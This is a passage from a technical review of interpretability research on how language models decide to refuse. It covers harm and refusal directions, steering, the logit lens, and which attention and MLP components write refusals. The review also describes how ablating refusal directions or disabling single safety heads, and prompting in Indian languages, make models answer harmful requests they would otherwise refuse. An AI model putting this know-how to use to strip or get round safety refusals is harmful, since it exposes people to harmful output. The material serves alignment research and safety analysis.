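Replication has also been mixed. When Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction in a similar test, 33% of replies flipped in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter version of the Llama test, which fixed the size of the added vector and compared the harm direction with random directions, the harm direction flipped no replies and moved them towards "safe". The reply inversion test therefore supports a separate harm direction in some models, but one cannot yet assume the same result in a new model.

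Zhao and colleagues used the clusters to build Latent Guard, a classifier that labels a request by how close its activation is to each harm cluster. On persuasion prompts that had led Qwen2 to answer harmful requests, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for moderation. This gives some further support to the distinction, because information about harm was still available in many cases where refusal had failed. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions more tightly.

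### What the refusal decision depends on

If harm and refusal are separate directions, the decision to refuse might depend on a narrow harm signal alone, or on everything the model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this mainly on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developer, Ai2, also publishes training checkpoints.

The comparison needed a second decision, so Reblitz-Richardson also computed a moral-judgment direction, the difference between the average activation before the model disapproved of something and the average before it approved. At the decision position, its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. These numbers are less informative than they look because activations at this position vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, out of several thousand, and with so few dimensions unrelated directions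 can easily have cosines of 0.4. Two decisions can also depend on the same information even if their directions are perpendicular.

Activation patching can test that dependence. Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of closely matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about keeping honest records of it. Patching information from one request into the run on its twin changes how far the activation extends along the refusal direction. The experiment then repeats the patch but lets through only the part that lies along $k$ directions separating moral from neutral text. The outcome is the fraction of the full effect that survives:

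$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift from the patch restricted to } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{shift from the full patch}}$$

The same calculation for the moral-judgment direction shows how much of the patch's effect on moral judgment remains. The refusal results below combine an original run of 23 pairs with a replication of 19.

| Moral directions let through ($k$) | Refusal (95% interval) | Moral judgment |
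|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

Refusal stopped rising after three directions, while moral judgment kept rising. A patch restricted to a single harm direction, built from the difference between harmful and harmless twins, reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, slightly more than all 16 moral directions together. Random directions reproduced almost none of it. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse using its perception of harm and little of the wider moral content it uses for moral judgment.

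The levelling-off is fairly convincing, but the numbers don't fully support the conclusion. The harm direction reproduces only a third of the effect, and about 76% of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions. Other differences between the twins may affect refusal more than the harm direction does.

The contrast with moral judgment is also uncertain. The closest direct estimate of the gap is 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson calculates that resolving it would take about 140 pairs. The 19 new pairs were inconclusive by themselves. The replication tested only the refusal curve, because the judgment figures came from the same set of twins in every run. The two fractions were much closer at layer 12 (0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment) than at layer 16, which the main experiment used.

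Finally, the experiment measured movement along a refusal direction, not actual refusals. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a related set of graded prompts, so there were few refusals to compare with that movement.

The results differed in the other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, also patched at layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broad moral content. The ablation experiment supports this. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral-judgment questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left it near 75%.

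In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal and the harm direction 0.38. With 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not tell whether Qwen was closer to Llama or to OLMo-3. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had no patching result. During its reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm. This is consistent with refusal depending on harm but can't establish that it does. Causal evidence supports the claim in the paper's title in one of the four models and counts against it in another.

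### One direction or many

Models refuse requests for many reasons, but the experiments so far treat refusal as one kind of behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six categories involved safety or content rules, such as hate speech and help with crimes. The other five covered requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, unanswerable requests, and harmless requests that the model wrongly refused.

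In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these low values, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had cosines above 0.95. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests. This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that refusal directions vary less across types of harm than harm directions do.

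Some of the similarity between the categories' directions comes from the method. For ten of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues drew the harmless prompts from the same pool, so they subtracted nearly the same average each time. If three averages lie in unrelated (perpendicular) directions from a common centre and are equally far from it, subtracting one from each of the other two gives two directions with a cosine of 0.5. Cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, and the model's behaviour is better evidence.

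Steering with any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. On a test set of 200 prompts, each made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Any directions would look alike once the model refuses nearly everything, so weaker settings give a more useful comparison. At settings where Gemma refused 65–71% of the harmless requests, steering with six of the directions made it refuse 95–100% of the harmful ones. This is consistent with the directions sharing one trade-off between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones, but Gemma already refused 89–97% of harmful requests at the weakest setting, which left little room for the directions to differ.

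The directions changed how the models refused. When Joad and colleagues asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma reply that it was an AI and could not steal. The direction for incomplete requests made it say it did not understand. Across 25 harmful prompts, every refusal along the first direction cited the model's limitations, while every refusal along the direction for inappropriate topics cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where several directions that did not come from safety prompts still produced mostly safety-based refusals.

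The effects of ablation were less uniform. On a pool of harmful requests from all the categories ("harmful" here includes any request the model should decline), ablating one category's direction turned 0–14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, 14–39% of Llama's and 1–74% of Qwen's. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised these figures to 81%, 70% and 87%. In a separate test of Gemma, ablating the general safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of incomplete, impossible and similar requests. The two tests are hard to reconcile, because ablating the same direction changed the outcome for only 1.8% of Gemma's pool, although about 65% of the pooled prompts were safety-related. Both tests suggest that no single category's direction captures refusal in general.

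Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many refusal directions without using categories at all. They used an optimisation method to search for directions that met two conditions. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal more likely, and ablating it had to stop refusal of harmful requests while leaving harmless answers alone. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ with no negative weights:

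$$\left\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

excluding the case where every weight is zero. In two dimensions, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the upper-right quarter of the plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that directions between the edges worked too. The weakest samples became less effective as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

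Perpendicular directions need not be independent. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating one refusal direction reduced the model's activation along a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one generally had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together reduced refusal further than ablating the mean-difference direction.

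The researchers interpret this as evidence of several independent mechanisms. As they acknowledge, the directions may be less distinct than that suggests, because the optimisation aimed all of them at the same target responses, which the researchers had generated with the mean-difference direction.

### How many directions can act as one control

A simplified model shows how these results can fit together. Suppose the later layers compute a single refusal score from the activation, and the model refuses when the score is high enough:

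$$s = w \cdot x$$

Steering along a direction $d$ changes the score by $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)$. Every direction with a positive cosine to $w$ therefore raises the score, and a larger $\alpha$ can make up for a smaller cosine. For example, if $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, adding one unit of (1, 0) raises the score by 0.6 and adding one unit of (0, 1) raises it by 0.8, although the two directions are perpendicular. In five or more dimensions, five mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of about 0.45 with $w$. A five-dimensional cone of directions can therefore induce refusal even if a single direction $w$ controls it. The parts of those directions perpendicular to $w$ don't affect the score, but they could affect other things, such as the reason the model gives for refusing.

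Unlike steering, ablation has no strength that an experimenter can increase to compensate for a poorly aligned direction. An activation of (3, 4) has a score of 5. Removing (1, 0) leaves a score of 3.2, removing (0, 1) leaves 1.8, and removing $w$ itself leaves zero. A direction that is good at inducing refusal can therefore be poor at stopping it. This could explain why Joad and colleagues found that single-category directions had similar effects under steering but were often weak under ablation. Mixing categories would average out much of what is specific to each one and leave a direction closer to $w$. The same reasoning could explain why ablating several independent directions together had a larger effect, since each would remove a different contribution to the score.

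Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary, and found some support for a shared core. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. In each of three Gemma layers, between 878 and 893 of the 16,384 features appeared on all 11 lists. The categories shared a pool of harmless prompts, which probably inflates this overlap too. Steering with the average of a category's top ten features also raised refusal, while random features had much weaker effects.

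A single linear score can't explain why ablating one direction weakens a perpendicular one in later layers. It also doesn't predict that ablating any direction in a cone should stop refusal, since ablating many of them would remove only part of the score. The refusals of incomplete and impossible requests that survived in Gemma also suggest that those requests lead to refusal partly by another route.

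## How the late layers write the refusal

In aligned chat models, MLPs near the end of the network usually contribute most of the difference in refusal evidence between harmful and harmless requests. Weng and colleagues measured this in 18 chat models, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports a similar late contribution in Sarvam-30B. These results show where refusal appears in the model's next-word scores. Refusal may be determined several layers earlier, but the evidence for that is less settled.

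### Reading words from an unfinished stream

After its last layer, a model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the stream $h$ at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$z(h) = W_U\,\phi(h)$$

Here $\phi$ is the final rescaling, and $z(h)$ contains a score for every token. Computing $z(h)$ at each layer shows when the stream starts to favour words such as "sorry".

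The lens can also be applied to directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of questions beyond a model's knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. The researchers further trained a Llama-3-8B model to give both. In its last layer, the direction common to both kinds of refusal raised the scores of "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the safety-refusal and knowledge-refusal directions separated "illegal" and "privacy", on the safety side, from "presently", on the knowledge side.

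The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent words in the same way as the last layer. If layer 12 computes the refusal verdict but stores it in a direction that only layer 28 converts into "sorry", the lens won't show the verdict until layer 28. The lens therefore tends to make verdicts look later than they are.

Direct logit attribution starts from the final score and works backwards. The final stream is a sum, so if we hold the rescaling factor $\sigma$ at its value for that run, the score of token $t$ is also a sum:

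$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{w_t}{\sigma}\cdot\Big(h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_r a_{k,r} + m_k\Big)\Big)$$

where $w_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for that token and $L$ is the number of layers. Multiplying out the brackets gives one number for each head and each MLP. If $w_t$ = (1, 2) and $\sigma$ = 1, a head that adds (2, 0) to the stream contributes 2 to the score, and an MLP that adds (−1, 3) contributes 5.

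This method counts only what a component adds to the score directly. If a head copies a harm signal to the decision position and a later MLP responds by writing "sorry", the method attributes the whole effect to the MLP. Much of the apparent disagreement over the roles of attention and MLPs comes from this limitation.

### Two scores for refusal

Weng and colleagues built two measures on the logit lens. The refusal evidence score (RES) compares a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal words with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance words:

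$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

The refusal words include "I", "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and the compliance words include "Sure", "Here", "First" and "Step". The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the next word is a refusal word rather than a compliance word. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 2 means that a refusal word is about seven times as likely as a compliance word.

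The refusal writing score (RWS) is the change in this evidence when one module adds its update to the stream. For the MLP in layer $\ell$, it is

$$\text{RWS}^{M}_\ell = \text{RES}(x_{\ell+1}) - \text{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell)$$

where $x_\ell$ and $a_\ell$ are again the stream entering the layer and the attention update, and $x_{\ell+1}$ is the stream after the MLP has added its own. The score for attention compares $x_\ell + a_\ell$ with $x_\ell$ in the same way. To find writing that responds to harm, the researchers average the score over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

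$$\Delta\text{RWS}_\ell = \overline{\text{RWS}}_{\ell,\,\text{harmful}} - \overline{\text{RWS}}_{\ell,\,\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose an MLP raises the evidence from −1 to 3 on harmful prompts and from −2 to −1.5 on harmless ones. Its writing scores are 4 and 0.5, a gap of 3.5. An MLP that raised the evidence by 4 on every prompt would push strongly towards refusal but have a gap of zero.

These gaps sum exactly to the final difference in refusal evidence between harmful and harmless prompts, because each module starts from the evidence the previous one left, and every prompt starts from the same template token at the decision position.

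### Where the evidence appears

In all 18 chat models, the MLPs' gaps added up to more than the attention layers' gaps. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the MLP total was 12.3 and the attention total was −0.05. The MLPs in that model thus account for the whole final difference, which means the odds of a refusal word are about 200,000 times higher after a harmful prompt.

Most of this writing happens in the late layers. In the median chat model, the last quarter of the network contributed 64% of the positive MLP gaps, compared with about 25% if they were spread evenly. The attention total is small partly because its positive and negative updates cancel. Negative attention gaps added up to 1.2 times the positive ones, compared with 0.32 times for MLPs.

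Any score of this kind depends on which words are on its list. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested a simpler measure, the probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would begin its answer with "I can't". About 88% of refusals began that way, but the measure separated refused prompts from answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.764. Weng and colleagues use a broader list, but it includes "I", which can also begin a helpful answer.

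The first check compared the refusal list with 16 random lists of the same size. The MLPs' positive gaps were 4.2 times as large for the refusal words as for the median random list, and attention's were 1.6 times as large. The second check replaced the refusal list with three alternatives, two of which came from words that separated each model's own refusals from its other answers. Across three models and all four lists, including the original, the MLP total exceeded the attention total in 11 of 12 cases, and the last layer made the largest single MLP contribution in 11 of 12.

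Qwen3-8B was the exception when comparing MLPs (7.2) with attention (7.7). Its list of compliance words included "three", "five" and "sentence", so it probably measured the subject of some harmless answers as well as the model's willingness to help.

A more serious problem is that the contributions to refusal are not reliably concentrated in the late layers when the prompt has no chat template. To compare aligned models with their base versions, Weng and colleagues also tested six pairs of models on plain text. The MLPs of all six aligned models still favoured refusal on harmful prompts, but the last quarter of the layers supplied between 15% and 79% of the positive contributions to refusal, and less than 25% in three models. The largest contribution came between 58% and 89% of the way through the network.

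The MLPs also begin writing the refusal well before that writing peaks. The first sustained run of MLP writing after the harm signal covers layers 14 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layers 21 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and layers 28 to 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. These positions are findings, but the order of the two stages follows from the selection rule, which looked for runs that continued past the layers with the harm signal.

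### Sarvam-30B: harm and refusal in six languages

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines one model, Sarvam-30B, in more detail. It is an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, with 19 layers numbered 0 to 18. All but the first are mixture-of-experts layers, which replace one large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. Each of these layers has 128 experts, and a router chooses six of them for each token. A shared expert is also always active.

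A model that refuses a request in English often answers the same request in another language. To find out why, the researchers used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

A failure to detect harm does not seem to be the main reason for the gap. At layer 11, the harm directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90 with the English direction and 0.95 with one another. A probe at that layer identified the prompt's language only 40% of the time, compared with 99.6% at layer 1 and 17% by chance. But the harm signal was stronger in English, where the difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages, so weaker detection may explain part of the gap.

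The study then compared runs in which the model refused with runs in which it answered. The two groups' average positions along the harm direction differed most at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75. Refusal is more likely when the harm signal is stronger, but many runs do not fit this pattern.

The model's refusal direction, which is the full difference between refused and answered runs, kept growing after layer 9. Its length was 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Its cosine with the harm direction stayed within 0.10 of zero at every layer.

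The raw lengths exaggerate the late growth because activations generally grow with depth, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes layer 18 as an outlier in this respect. The study also measured harm at the end of the input and refusal at the point of the verdict, so the two directions could have a low cosine partly because the model represents things differently at those positions.

### Steering once and steering at every token

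If the late layers simply read the harm signal, strengthening it in the middle of the network should raise the score of refusal words at the output. The study added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the network and followed the log-probability of a refusal word with the logit lens:

| Layer | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
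| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

The effect had mostly faded by layer 14 and had reversed by the output. Steering at layer 15 alone did nothing, and steering several layers at once extended the effect by only one or two layers.

Adding the same direction at layer 10 for every generated token worked much better, producing refusals for 65% of the harmful prompts the model had previously answered (95% interval 50–78%) and for 4% of harmless prompts. A random direction of the same length produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful prompts. The study concludes that Sarvam-30B forms its verdict gradually during generation, rather than deriving it from the harm signal in one pass.

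That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A log-probability of −38 means that a refusal word has practically no chance of coming next, with or without steering. This is unsurprising in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a test before a verdict is due can't show much about how the model reaches one. Steering at every token could also affect the answer through the written reasoning. If steering makes that reasoning describe the request as harmful, later tokens can draw on the description even if no single forward pass carries the signal to the output.

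### A late writer and a late opponent

The study first used direct logit attribution to find out which components write the refusal in Sarvam-30B. The expert blocks in layers 14 to 16 raised the score of the refusal word. In the last two layers, large contributions partly cancelled, with −3.0 from the experts in layer 17, +2.5 from the experts in layer 18 and −2.0 from attention in layer 18.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* then multiplied each component's output by the gradient, the rate at which the refusal score changes with that output. Unlike direct attribution, this includes effects that pass through later components. In layer 18, the experts now contributed +9.5 and attention −8.9, while every other component was near zero. The paper interprets this as the experts writing the refusal and attention opposing it.

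Some of this opposition follows from the arithmetic. Because of the final rescaling, doubling the whole stream leaves every score unchanged, so the contributions of all its parts must, to a first approximation, sum to zero. A contribution of +9.5 from the last expert block therefore requires −9.5 from the rest of the stream. Nearly all of that negative contribution comes from one attention layer, which the arithmetic does not require.

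Changing the components gives stronger evidence. The study scaled or edited them and counted how many harmful prompts changed from an answer to a refusal. It also measured the cost in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text:

| Intervention | Missed refusals recovered | Perplexity relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Halve attention output in layer 18 | 54% | 1.09 |
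| Reduce attention output in layer 18 to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double expert output in layer 18 | 50% (six prompts) | 2.16 |
| Triple the shared expert's output in layer 18 | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit eight selected attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Ablate four selected attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |
| Add the harm direction at layer 10 for every token | 65% | Not measured |

Halving the last attention layer's output recovered about half of the missed refusals with little damage to the model, which refused only one of 35 harmless prompts. This supports the claim that the layer suppresses refusal. But reducing the output further recovered fewer refusals and damaged the model more, so the layer also has other functions. Strengthening the experts did heavy damage, and its 50% recovery figure comes from six prompts whose answers degraded instead of becoming clean refusals.

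Editing individual heads did not raise the refusal rate above the 3% of prompts that the model refused anyway. This test is weaker than the others because most of its outputs hit the length limit before the model reached a verdict. The recovery rates come from different sets of prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.

According to the study, the language gap may arise because a shared harm signal reaches different experts depending on the language, and some of those experts may write the refusal less reliably. For each language, the study identified the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The overlap between the English list and those for the Indian languages (experts on both lists divided by experts on either) was 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at layer 18, about what would be expected by chance.

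Part of this account also held in a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Gradient attribution again showed a late expert block writing refusal (+10.2 in layer 47) and attention opposing it (−10.2 in layer 40). The final rescaling would lead one to expect a negative contribution of about that size somewhere, so the equal sizes are less striking than they look.

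In Qwen3-30B-A3B, strengthening the expert blocks across a band of layers raised refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59%, before the gains levelled off and the text broke down. Damping the opposing attention barely changed perplexity, but the study doesn't report how many refusals this recovered. The model also doesn't write out its reasoning, so it can't be used to test the claim that refusal builds up during generation.

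### Written late is not the same as decided late

A component writes the verdict if it raises the scores of refusal words. The model has decided once changes to the harm signal no longer alter the outcome. These can happen in different layers, and in Sarvam-30B they seem to. When the study varied the layer at which it added the harm direction for every token, the share of missed refusals it recovered was:

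| Layer steered | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals recovered | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

The study placed the commitment around layers 11 and 12 because of the sharp drop after layer 10. This is well before layer 18, where the model writes the refusal most strongly. The logit lens gives some support for this placement, since by layer 9 the stream already favoured English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful", even when the prompt was in an Indian language.

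The drop has other possible explanations. The steering strength was the same at every layer, but activations grow with depth, so steering may have had less effect in later layers. The late layers may also represent harm differently, so that a harm direction no longer affects what they compute. More importantly, halving the attention output in layer 18, the last layer, still changed about half of the outcomes. If a change there can turn an answer into a refusal that often, the decision was not final by layer 12, although the steering results do show that the harm signal has most of its influence before then.

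Models also commit to a refusal at different layers. Reblitz-Richardson finds that Llama-3.1-8B commits before layer 16 and OLMo-3-7B at layer 16 or later, although both have 32 layers. Llama's commitment roughly coincides with the first sustained refusal writing at layers 14 to 18 and comes well before most of the writing in the last quarter.

Son and colleagues propose that refusal follows a "commit-then-specify" sequence, in which a model first commits to refusing and later specifies the reason. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, an answerable version of it, one that the model should refuse for safety, and a harmless version of that. The directions for the two types of refusal were most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the network, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. Differences specific to each type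 became large only in the last layers.

On this account, some of the late writing determines why the model refuses, not whether it does. That would fit the late neurons in Qwen3-4B that changed the refusal template without producing harmful compliance. The evidence for an early commitment is less direct. Two directions can be similar before the model has committed to refusing, because the prompts share some feature that later leads to refusal. Adding either direction at the layer where they were most similar did generally increase refusals, strongly in Llama but only slightly in Gemma. The late differences may also look sharper than they are, because Son and colleagues did not correct their projections for activations growing with depth.

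### Attention or MLPs

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, seem to contradict the finding that MLPs write the refusal. They took a mean-difference refusal direction $r$ from one layer in each of four models. They then selected 28–48% of the earlier attention and MLP modules, enough to reproduce most of the direction's effect on refusal, and measured how much each selected module had contributed to $r$. For a module $c$ whose average output differs by $r_c$ between harmful and harmless prompts, the contribution is

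$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Together, the selected modules accounted for 50–63% of the direction. Among them, attention modules made the largest individual contributions in all four models. The MLPs' contributions were smaller and spread over more layers, and two MLPs in Qwen3-4B contributed negatively.

The choice of models does not explain the conflict. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B appear in both studies, and in both of them Weng and colleagues found more refusal writing from MLPs than from attention. The two studies measured different layers and different quantities:

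| Study | Quantity | Layers | Larger contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | How readable harm is in each update | All | Attention |
| Weng and colleagues | Change in the scores of refusal words | All | MLPs |
| Siu and colleagues | Contribution to a mid-network refusal direction | First 13 to 19 (selected modules only) | Attention |
| *Localizing Safety Alignment* | Refusals gained by transplanting weights | All | MLPs |

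Siu and colleagues took the direction at layer 13, 14, 17 or 19, depending on the model, and could only decompose the layers before it. Those layers make up roughly the first half of each network, so they never measured the late MLPs. At that depth, a difference between harmful and harmless prompts may also be mostly a harm signal. Attention has to supply that signal first, since MLPs can't read other token positions. Their result therefore agrees with the finding that harm is easier to read from attention updates, but it doesn't test the claim about late MLPs.

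They also found that the selected MLPs tended to push towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, while attention changed more with the content. Both studies subtract the results for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, which cancels any constant push. This push therefore can't be the late writing that Weng and colleagues measured, which is by definition stronger for harmful prompts.

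The transplant experiments test which weights carry refusal from an aligned model to an unaligned one. In its largest test, *Localizing Safety Alignment* used 100 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. Transplanting all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, and transplanting all the attention weights produced 8. The MLPs in these models have roughly four to seven times as many weights as the attention layers, so the MLP transplant was a much larger change. It was also less selective, producing refusals on 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

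These transplants give little evidence that the late layers in particular produce refusals. Transplanting the last five layers, with attention and MLPs together, produced only 8 refusals. The best single block of MLPs, in layers 8 to 11, produced 13, so no small group of layers accounted for most of the behaviour. Late MLPs may still write the refusal words but depend on a signal from transplanted weights earlier in the network.

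Findings still conflict on whether late attention heads write the refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) concludes from probing and patching that many late heads together commit the model to refusing, with no single head dominant. In Sarvam-30B, however, the last attention layer opposed refusal, and across the 18 chat models attention had little net effect on the scores of refusal words. Patching a head includes its effects on later MLPs, while the writing score assigns those effects to the MLPs. Late heads could therefore help cause a refusal without writing it. When Weng and colleagues patched attention and then restored later MLP outputs, much of the effect on refusal disappeared in most of the models they tested, as this explanation predicts.

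## Finding safety heads by switching them off

Measures based on word scores can miss attention heads that contribute to a refusal without directly raising the scores of refusal words. Ablation can find these heads because it also measures their effects through later layers. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling just one of the 1,024 heads made the model answer most harmful requests. But this result depended on the method used to disable the head, and in a newer model a similar effect required removing about 90 heads.

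### Four ways to remove a head

At token position $i$, a head averages vectors $v_j$ from that position and the earlier ones:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are never negative and add up to 1. They determine which tokens the head copies from. Suppose that a head reads three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 8, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its output is 6.5. Suppose also that its average output over a set of reference prompts is 2. The head's output then depends on how an experimenter removes it:

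| Method | What replaces the output | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Scaling | A small fraction of the output (here a tenth) | 0.65 |
| Mean ablation | The head's average over reference prompts | 2 |
| Flattened attention | The unweighted average of the tokens' vectors | 3 |

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces zero ablation to a 2019 study of the language model BERT, in which most of the 144 heads mattered little. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how zero ablation differs from mean ablation by splitting a head's output into a constant average (2 in its example) and a part that varies with the prompt (4.5). Mean ablation removes only the varying part, while zero ablation removes both. If later layers rely on the constant part, zero ablation will damage the model even when the head carries no information about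 the request.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant output that harms the model least. Any constant deletes everything the component carried about the prompt, so any additional harm from another constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, the least harmful constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation was due to spoofing.

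The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation can also matter little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems. Scores fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, compared with 6% for five random heads.

Flattening a head's attention stops it from selecting which tokens to copy from, though its output still depends on the prompt. This can replace a signal about one alarming phrase with an average of the whole request, which later layers might treat as a sign that the request is harmless.

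### Ships and Sahara

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, used flattening and scaling to search for safety heads. Their first score, Ships (Safety Head ImPortant Score), measures how much disabling a head $h$ changes the model's next-word probabilities after a harmful request $q$. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

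$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p_h(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the intact model, and $p_h(t)$ is its probability with the head disabled. The score is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

The score counts any change, whether or not it makes a refusal less likely. Suppose that a model can begin its answer with only three words, and that "I" leads to "I cannot":

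| | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Head A disabled | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.46 |
| Head B disabled | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Head A's Ships score is nearly five times head B's, yet switching off A changes only the wording of the model's refusals, while switching off B makes it comply half the time. Zhou and colleagues argue that aligned models refuse in such uniform language that any departure from it probably moves the model towards answering. This is reasonable, but the neurons in Qwen3-4B that changed only the refusal template are a counterexample. Ships is best used to pick candidate heads, which experimenters then have to test by letting the model write its answers.

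A second version of Ships scores a head on a whole set of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues collected the last layer's activations for all the requests and extracted their main patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard method for summarising a large table of numbers. They did this with and without the head, which gave two sets of $r$ perpendicular directions, $U$ and $U_h$. The score adds up the principal angles between them:

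$$\text{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \arccos \sigma_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of $U^{\top}U_h$. With one direction in each set, this is simply the angle between two lines. It is 0° if removing the head leaves the pattern as it was and 90° if the new pattern is unrelated to the old one. Like the first version, it measures the size of a change and not its effect on refusal.

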